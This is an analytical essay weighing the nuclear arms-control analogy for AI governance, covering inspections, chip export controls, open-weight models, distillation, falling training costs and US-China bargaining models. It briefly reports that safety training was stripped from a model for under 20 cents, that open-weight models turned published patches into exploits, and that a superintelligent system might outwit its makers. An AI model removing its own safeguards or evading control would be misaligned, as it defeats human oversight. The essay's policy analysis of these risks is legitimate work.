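Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that states let inspectors in because the technology is niche. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about the host's tanks or aircraft. During the NPT negotiations in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear program.

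Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

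Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses had come to depend on space. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

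### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI will look like civilian AI from the outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. They expect states to refuse that access because AI will be part of so many other systems.

If they are right, AI resembles nuclear technology in the way people usually mean by dual use, since outsiders struggle to tell peaceful from military work in both. But people use AI more widely, and by their account the narrow use of nuclear technology made inspections tolerable.

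The placement is open to challenge, though, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded anything that only enables or improves other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They note that states have never agreed to limit the excluded technologies, but they attribute this partly to how little anyone would have gained from mutual restraint. If advanced AI could escape everyone's control, states might gain a great deal from restraint, and the record on electricity would be a poor guide to whether they would agree to limit AI.

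Their scheme also assumes that a treaty has to separate military from civilian use, but an AI agreement might not need to. A limit on the compute anyone may use to train a model would apply to armies and companies alike, and inspectors would have to recognize a large training run but not determine its purpose. The consultants of 1946 took the same approach to uranium mines. It makes cheating easier to define, but inspectors in a data center might still see trade secrets or military work.

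Five cases are also weak support for the word "insurmountable", especially as one of them is the motor vehicle. Vaynman and Volpe say elsewhere in the article that technology does not determine whether states cooperate, and their account of rockets shows that designers can make a technology's military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviewed, recommends doing this deliberately for AI. The dead zone is a convincing prediction for a broad ban on military AI, but a weaker one for a narrow limit on the largest training runs.

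For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for drones, but such rules would be of little use against the kind of catastrophe Guerreschi wants to prevent.

### The main differences

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is one of the most direct attacks on the analogy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and they expect most of its applications to be commercial, or military but not weapons. Nuclear technology has one use of overwhelming political importance, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They add that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium. Accepting tight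 limits on AI might also disrupt a state's economy more than giving up nuclear weapons, which could leave nearly all of it unchanged.

Private companies also lead the development of AI and pay for most AI research. The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of more than sixty specialists in February 2026, and its report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. In 1946 the American government could offer to hand over its atomic plants because it controlled them. A president who wanted to put AI under an international body would first have to persuade or compel the companies that own it.

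In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds one useful similarity between AI and nuclear technology. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can each decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. In both cases, many people are uneasy about giving one person so much power. But the harm from AI comes later, through whoever misuses the model. Gibbons quotes a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay in which LaRoche and Panda argue that nuclear weapons hold "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a widely usable capability. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from the following month, LaRoche and Panda (2026) concluded that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

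Gibbons also criticizes calling AI development a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in early 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". These officials draw a reason to race from the 1940s, though Guerreschi finds a reason to cooperate in the same decade.

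AI has also had no event comparable to Hiroshima. The bombing and the American announcement that followed showed every government at once that atomic weapons existed and what they could do. Panda suggests that AI may never have such a moment, and may instead improve gradually and spread as electricity and aviation did, with its political effects drawn out over many years.

In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman compares the bomb with superintelligence and argues that governments might not notice when a rival had built something decisive. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviets had a bomb, and nobody has an equivalent way to detect superintelligence.

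People disagree about AI's dangers far more than they ever did about the bomb's. Participants in the February 2026 meeting described the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and the risks of AI as uncertain and changing. In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn still thought it unclear whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. By September 2026 Gibbons cited experts who warned of AI-assisted biological weapons and of cyberattacks on essential infrastructure, so this gap may be narrowing. Agreement about the danger also had limited effect in 1946, since Hiroshima had only hardened Stalin's commitment to building a bomb.

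The last major difference is in how military advantage grows. Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear weapons are nearly all-or-nothing, since even an old, crude bomb transforms its owner's position. Sam Winter-Levy made the related point, on a podcast from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that once states have nuclear weapons, contests between them depend less on who has the larger arsenal than on who is willing to take greater risks. A government with enough warheads can therefore accept a limit on its arsenal without losing much. With AI, a better system is generally worth more than a worse one, and nobody has identified a level of capability that counts as enough.

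This contrast applies better to the later Cold War than to 1946, when the United States had only a handful of bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, although they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. If it did, AI would be more like the bomb, but each side would also have a stronger reason to build it first.

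One difference might make agreement easier. A bomb has no aims of its own, but Rehman notes that a superintelligent system might outwit the people who made it. If governments believed this, winning the race to build one would appeal to them less, because the winner could lose control of it. American leaders in 1946 did not have this worry about their bombs, which was one reason they were reluctant to give them up.

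### Whether the comparison needs a close likeness

Hatz accepts that the differences are large. She replies that the critics treat the analogy as a proposal to copy nuclear institutions, when researchers also use it in three other ways.

1. They borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because their rivals could sabotage it.
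2. They look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A difference between the technologies can itself be a warning, if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.
3. They widen the range of options. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and it is harder to dismiss such a plan as absurd when the United States once proposed one.

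These uses need some common ground between the two technologies, but much less than copying an institution would. Even critics of the comparison find it useful in places. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) says that nuclear experience still offers useful guidance on verification.

Hatz's method somewhat favors the analogy because she included only works that draw on a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and researchers who think the comparison is worthless seldom write those. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but not of whether the lessons they draw are correct.

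Her reply defends the study of nuclear history well, but it gives much less support to the second-chance claim, which is about what states can achieve. The concepts are as useful for planning a race as for planning a treaty, and the warnings mostly concern what went wrong. The boldest precedent, the 1946 plan, shows that a government can propose international control and win a majority for it at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, but not that its main rival will accept it.

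The nuclear comparison supports the claim that AI offers a second chance at global governance only if AI shares the features that eventually made nuclear agreements possible. Two of the most important were that governments controlled the technology and that inspectors could visit a nuclear plant without learning much beyond what they came to check. AI currently has neither feature. A treaty aimed at the largest training runs might avoid some of the difficulty, but the case for it would depend on facts about chips and data centers and very little on their similarity to uranium.

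Even if AI were exactly like nuclear technology, that would not be enough to predict whether global governance would succeed. Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology the same way from 1945 through 2020, but the Baruch Plan failed in that period and the NPT succeeded. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the NPT to a change in politics: by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

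## Whether AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons

The NPT was meant to keep nuclear weapons in few hands, and an AI authority would have to do the same for advanced AI. Nuclear weapons have essentially spread only when a government decided to build them and spent years making the fissile material. AI can spread in two ways. A developer can train a new frontier model, which takes a great many chips and a lot of money and has a fair amount in common with building a bomb. Someone can also copy the weights of a finished model over an internet connection, which is almost nothing like building a bomb.

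### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them. Nine states have them today: the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, North Korea, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan, and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

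Part of the explanation is physical. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets its "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics want much lower figures, and a paper on the website of NPEC, a nonproliferation research group, repeats an earlier proposal to divide both by about eight. Producing the material is the hard part, whatever the right amount. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapons uranium.

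The glossary estimates that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Both estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested its methods.

The NPT added a political bargain to the physical barrier. States gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. IAEA inspectors compare each state's declarations of nuclear material with their own measurements and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. These safeguards also help the states that accept them by giving each some evidence that its neighbors are not building the bomb either. But for decades inspectors looked mostly at sites that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a large secret enrichment program,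 which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

Many countries that could have built a bomb decided against it. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own. It pressed South Korea to stop a weapons program in the 1970s and Taiwan to end one in 1988. Sweden gave up its plans in the late 1960s. After returning to civilian rule, Argentina and Brazil abandoned their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's plants.

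Researchers disagree about which pressures mattered most. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s American sanctions had been poor at stopping nuclear weapons programs already under way, but had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. This success is easy to miss because the United States doesn't impose these sanctions on countries that never start a program.

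Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, put more weight on the builders' own failings. All seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average. He blamed leaders who interfered with their scientists. Such explanations are hard to choose between because there are so few cases and because countries under American protection were often the ones most exposed to American sanctions.

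The worst failure of nuclear export control involved a supplier outside any government's export system. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s and took home designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium with far less electricity than the diffusion plants of the 1940s. Pakistan used centrifuges in its bomb program. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with parts from workshops in several countries. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and the network collapsed within months. Libya had also bought a bomb design, but it never came close to producing enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Export controls had failed to stop the designs and parts from spreading, but buyers still had to enrich the uranium themselves, which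 was the slowest part of the work.

### What a newcomer needs

The table compares building a bomb with the two ways of getting a capable AI model.

| | Building a nuclear weapon | Training a frontier model | Running a copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Thousands of advanced chips and the power to run them | The weights and a few chips |
| Knowledge | Basic principles are public; enrichment and weapon engineering take years to master | Much is public; companies keep their best methods secret | Little |
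| Cost | Usually billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | From almost nothing to the price of a small server |
| Time | About 7 to 17 years on average in successful projects | Months, for a team that has the chips | Hours |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Methods leak, but each run needs its own compute | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
| Ease of detection | Plants are large, though Iraq hid some | Data centers are large, but outsiders cannot see what runs inside | Very hard to detect |
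| Who can do it | Ten states have | A handful of companies | Anyone with the file and suitable hardware |

Critics of the nuclear analogy are usually thinking of the last column, while people who propose controls on compute are thinking of the middle one, and each group is right about the column it has in mind.

### Chips at the factory and after sale

The chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compared it with the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporters. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments that control such steps can limit who gets the chips, as the United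 States has tried to do with China since 2022.

The chips are no longer concentrated once they leave the factory, because many companies in many countries buy them for ordinary business. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

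At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million buys roughly 5,300 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, they would together complete 10^25 operations in 54 days and 10^26 in about a year and a half. One smuggling operation of this size could therefore support a serious training project, but it could not complete a run of 10^26 operations at a competitive pace.

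Smuggled plutonium would be a far worse problem than smuggled AI chips. A significant quantity of plutonium metal, roughly enough for one bomb, takes up less than half a liter, and someone with the right workshop could turn it into bomb components within days. A chip smuggler has to move thousands of chips, and the buyer then has to house, connect and power them. Smuggling may therefore be easier to control for AI than for nuclear weapons.

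Export controls also work only on countries that lack chips. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15 percent. China's share is still enough to train strong models. Belfield also stated that his proposals assume compute will keep driving progress, and that they would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

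### Open-weight models and stolen weights

Most copying of AI models is legal, because companies publish open-weight models that anyone may download. In 2026 the strongest of these came from Chinese developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Moonshot announced the largest of them, Kimi-K3, in July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

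Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October, according to its page *Open-weight models*.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two open models with closed ones on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The better of the two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in the institute's tests of models released in the first nine months of 2025.

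Some of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train on. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. All these estimates count from the day a company releases a closed model, so they leave out any time the company had the model before then. Even so, they are all under a year.

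Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and the developer can no longer monitor its use, ban a user or repair a safeguard. Removing the safeguards is also easy. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. The model was closed, but customers could retrain it through its maker's service. Keeping weights private therefore does not protect the safeguards by itself, though it lets the maker shut the service down.

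Thieves could get the same result without the developer's consent. RAND, a research organization, ranks the security of AI companies on five levels. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met the third, at which it could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", or the higher levels needed against a hostile state.

Few companies make good open-weight models, which is the most encouraging fact about these models for anyone hoping to control AI. They trail the leading models by months largely because those companies choose to publish, and the Chinese government could stop most of them from doing so. Without publication, AI would spread through theft, imitation and independent training, which are slower or harder.

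Neither government seems eager to make that trade. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize (the cybersecurity news site The Record covered the report). The chairs called this a security risk and wanted the models kept out of federal contract work, but also recommended building up American open models, which would add to the supply of open models.

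Gomes argues that restricting downloadable weights may backfire. Most countries cannot train leading models, so these weights are their main way to use AI without depending on a foreign cloud company. If governments cut off access without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unaudited private copies. The chip-smuggling case is some evidence for this, but nobody has yet tried a coordinated halt to the release of dangerous weights, so his prediction about weights remains untested.

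### Distillation

A developer who cannot get a strong model's weights can still learn from its answers through distillation, which means asking a "teacher" model many questions and training a smaller "student" model on the responses. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents to show that the practice has become common in China. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further.

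In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Officials from the two countries had argued about distillation in Chengdu in July, when the Americans warned that some of it might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

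The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Chinese developers use the method widely, but not how much of the progress it caused. A distilled model does not gain every ability of the model it learns from, and it still needs compute. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so a country that relied on it entirely would always be following someone else.

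A company that sells access to its AI model is also selling material that rivals could use to train their own models, whereas a country that buys electricity from a foreign reactor gets no plutonium for a bomb.

### The falling compute requirement

Even if nobody published, stole or distilled a model, other developers could eventually train its equal themselves, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They merged the scores from many tests into one capability number, C, and modeled it as

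C = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the F needed for a given capability C can fall each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), which is about six.

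At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^23, a thousandth as many, after

ln 1000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years.

With chips of the speed assumed above, the larger run takes about 69 million chip-hours and the smaller one about 69,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the larger run costs about $140 million and the smaller one about $140,000, and 100 chips could finish the smaller run in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also improve, performing 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, which would cut the time needed for a thousandfold fall in cost to about 3.4 years.

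The amount of material needed for a bomb has not fallen in this way. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, in 1980, used a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*), and the current edition uses the same figure. Centrifuges, which Khan sold, made the material easier to produce, but they were one large improvement over several decades, and the buyer still had years of work to do.

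The figure of 3.9 years depends heavily on the sixfold annual reduction, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year, depending on which Llama family they used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the requirement halved every 8.4 months.

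| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Time to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | None | Never |
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 7.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50-fold | 1.8 years |

The calculation also assumes that algorithms improve equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that they may not, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. If that pattern is common, someone limited to 10^23 operations would miss part of the benefit and have to wait longer than 3.9 years. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked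 the data to test this. The newcomer would also need to know the best methods, which companies try to keep secret.

Other evidence suggests a shorter wait. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147 on the capability index using an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. Less than seven months later, in January 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 using about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly 86 times less compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, so this pair of models cannot establish a general rate, but it does show that a follower may need far less compute than the leader used.

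Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. He also reported that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had used far fewer operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). At the sixfold rate, a requirement of 10^25 operations would fall to 10^23 in 2.6 years.

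In *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. The writer pointed out that such agreements need dangerous models to stay out of reach of small, unmonitored clusters, and wondered whether that time was nearly over. Another user replied that since the disclosure covered only "most" models, the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26 operations. The reply is fair, but even the models below that threshold were good enough to advance the frontier. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators start at 10^25 operations instead.

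### Old capabilities and the frontier

New capabilities have been getting more expensive, even as old ones get cheaper. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. This ranking is incomplete because about half the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

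If a frontier of 10^26 operations kept growing at that pace, it would reach almost 3 × 10^28 in the 3.9 years it would take for the compute needed to match today's models to fall to 10^23. Hundreds of universities and small companies could then train such models, while the leaders used well over 200,000 times as much compute on their newest ones. Kaplan's report that Anthropic stayed at the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed is a reason for caution here too. Still, a small group of companies has the most chips, the best unpublished methods and the first use of each new model for research, so these companies could stay at the frontier for years even as less advanced capabilities spread.

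How much this helps depends on the danger. Some dangers come from having better AI than others do. A government that wants to break into a rival's networks needs better AI than the rival's defenders have, and a four-year-old model would not be good enough. Here, an agreement among the few leaders in AI would address most of the danger. Other dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If a future model could guide an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, an equally capable model would be about as dangerous four years later, unless vaccines or controls on laboratory materials had improved. Safeguards can hold off the spread of plutonium indefinitely, but an authority could only delay the spread of such a model.

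A crude bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, but after eighty years of progress, private groups still cannot build one because fissile material is scarce. By contrast, any dangerous capability that leading AI developers achieve will probably become cheap within a decade, on all but the slowest estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Likelihood of spread and harm per case

AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, but this does not make it more dangerous overall. The expected harm depends on how many people have a capability, how likely they are to misuse it, and how much damage each misuse does. AI models have vastly more users than nuclear weapons have owners, but each misuse of AI has so far done far less harm than a nuclear explosion would.

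Criminals and other small groups pose a greater risk with AI than with nuclear weapons. No such group has ever had a nuclear weapon, and there is good evidence that open-weight models can help hackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that one full attempt on its main simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model stalled partway, so the test probably overstates what it could do against a well-run company. However, a small gang could hold a badly run hospital to ransom with a model that is far from perfect.

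The case is much weaker for terrorists who want to kill on a nuclear scale. Even with a model's advice, they would still need to obtain uranium. Experts worry more about biological weapons because these need less exotic materials. But the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured concern hacking and general ability, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. Nobody has shown that today's downloadable models make a biological attack of that size likely.

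Cheap AI gives states without nuclear weapons some advantages, including better espionage and cyberattacks. No one has shown that it also lets them deter an invasion by threatening unacceptable destruction, as nuclear weapons do. The worst outcomes people fear from the nuclear powers and the leading AI companies, such as losing control of a very capable system, would come from the most advanced systems and could happen even if AI didn't spread.

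Nonproliferation tools work better on some actors than on others. Washington could press South Korea not to build nuclear weapons by offering protection and threatening to withdraw it, because South Korea was an identifiable state that relied on the alliance for its defense. The same methods could work on the few states and companies that train frontier models, but they would do little to restrain an anonymous person who has downloaded one.

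Unlike nuclear weapons, AI can help potential victims protect themselves. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Open-weight models can help too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

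Henry Papadatos of the safety organization SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. The Firefox result supports his view, since the attackers' information came from the defenders' own repairs. Four to seven months is a useful head start for a large software company with a security team, but many smaller organizations take longer than that to install an update. Defense also works better against damage that can be undone, such as a network outage that a company can fix from backups, than against deaths from a released pathogen.

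## Why rival powers would accept or refuse joint control

The strongest AI models still come from a few companies in the United States and China, so an agreement on the most dangerous AI would depend above all on those two countries. Each would have to prefer shared control to its chance of winning outright.

### A model of the choice

In an invented example, two countries, A and B, can either put their most advanced AI under joint control or race to develop it. Joint control is worth c to each. Winning the race is worth w, losing is worth nothing, and A wins with probability p. On average, then, racing is worth pw to A and (1 − p)w to B. A accepts joint control if c ≥ pw, and B accepts if c ≥ (1 − p)w.

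Suppose c is 60 and w is 100. A signs only if its chance of winning is 0.6 or less, and B signs only if A's chance is 0.4 or more, so they agree only when the race is close. Outside that range, only the leading country refuses.

If the race has probability q of ruining both countries, for example through war or loss of control over AI, A signs when c ≥ (1 − q)pw. With q at 0.3, both countries sign whenever A's chance of winning, p, is between about 0.14 and 0.86. Once q reaches 0.4, even a country certain to win the race would sign.

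Two other changes also widen the range:

| Assumption | Value of racing to A | Both sign when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 100 and losing 0 | 100p | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| The race has a 30 percent chance of ruining both | 70p | 0.14 and 0.86 |
| Losing costs 50 | 150p − 50 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Winning is worth only 75 | 75p | 0.20 and 0.80 |

The more a country fears losing the race to build advanced AI, the more reason it has to agree to joint control. But it also has more to fear from a partner that cheats, so it will care more about whether inspectors could detect cheating.

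The political scientist James Fearon argues that a country would gain less than many people assume from being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and Fearon also includes AI that surpasses them. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right in an operation it could never fully test. The rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in case missile defenses became perfect. A country with far better AI would still find it dangerous to invade a nuclear power.

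Fearon's argument is strongest on invasion. He admits he is not sure what anyone could do against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. A winner might also gain a great deal economically without invading anyone.

### Why a payment might not close the deal

When the leader, A, refuses equal terms, both countries could still do better than racing if B compensated A. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning the race (p = 0.7) and there is no risk of ruin (q = 0). Racing is then worth 70 to A and 30 to B, while joint control is worth 60 to each. If B gave A something worth 20, A would end up with 80 and B with 40, each 10 better off than in a race. Some transfer of this kind exists whenever joint control is worth more to the two countries combined than racing is (2c > (1 − q)w), whatever the value of p.

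This reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagined two states that can divide $100 or fight for all of it, with even odds and a cost of $20 each. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Because war destroys value, rational states should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war, and Fearon asked what could stop them.

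States have often paid each other, and Fearon cites the United States' purchase of Alaska from Russia. For AI, Miles Brundage suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that access to advanced chips and early commercial benefits could depend on compliance with safety standards. But the United States would mostly be providing these benefits, and in the model the leader has to receive the payment. China could offer trade concessions or a secure supply of gallium and germanium, over which it has a near monopoly, according to the historian Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

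The treaty could also compensate the leader through its terms, for example by giving it a larger share of the jointly controlled compute. A treaty that gives the leader 80 and the follower 40 has the same effect as one that gives each side 60, plus a payment of 20 from the follower to the leader. The follower may still reject the unequal treaty as an attempt to make the leader's advantage permanent.

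Keeping the bargain is harder than finding one. Joint control could give B access to A's best methods, which would make any later race even. B would then expect 50 from racing but only 40 from the treaty, so it would have a reason to quit. If A foresees this, it will refuse to sign, because an even race later is worth 50 to A and a race now is worth 70. Paying A 20 in advance does not help, since A could keep the payment and return to racing before sharing anything.

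Fearon calls this a commitment problem and finds it in disputes over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. However, Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer sharply changes the military odds. If AI can be shared in small enough steps, each side could stop before the other gained much.

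Small steps would not work if the advantage were indivisible. Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible, because states can pay each other, link several issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to divide construction contracts. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI's strategic value is continuous, which supports his view because a country could then give up part of a lead and keep the rest. Superintelligence might be an exception if its first owner could dominate everyone else permanently. Two states could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no way to make the winner share the benefits.

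Rivals may also disagree about who is likely to win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5, their expected payoffs from racing add up to 130. Joint control offers only 120 in total, so no payment between them can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving that strength might expose secrets the other could use.

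### The monopoly of 1946 and the treaty of 1968

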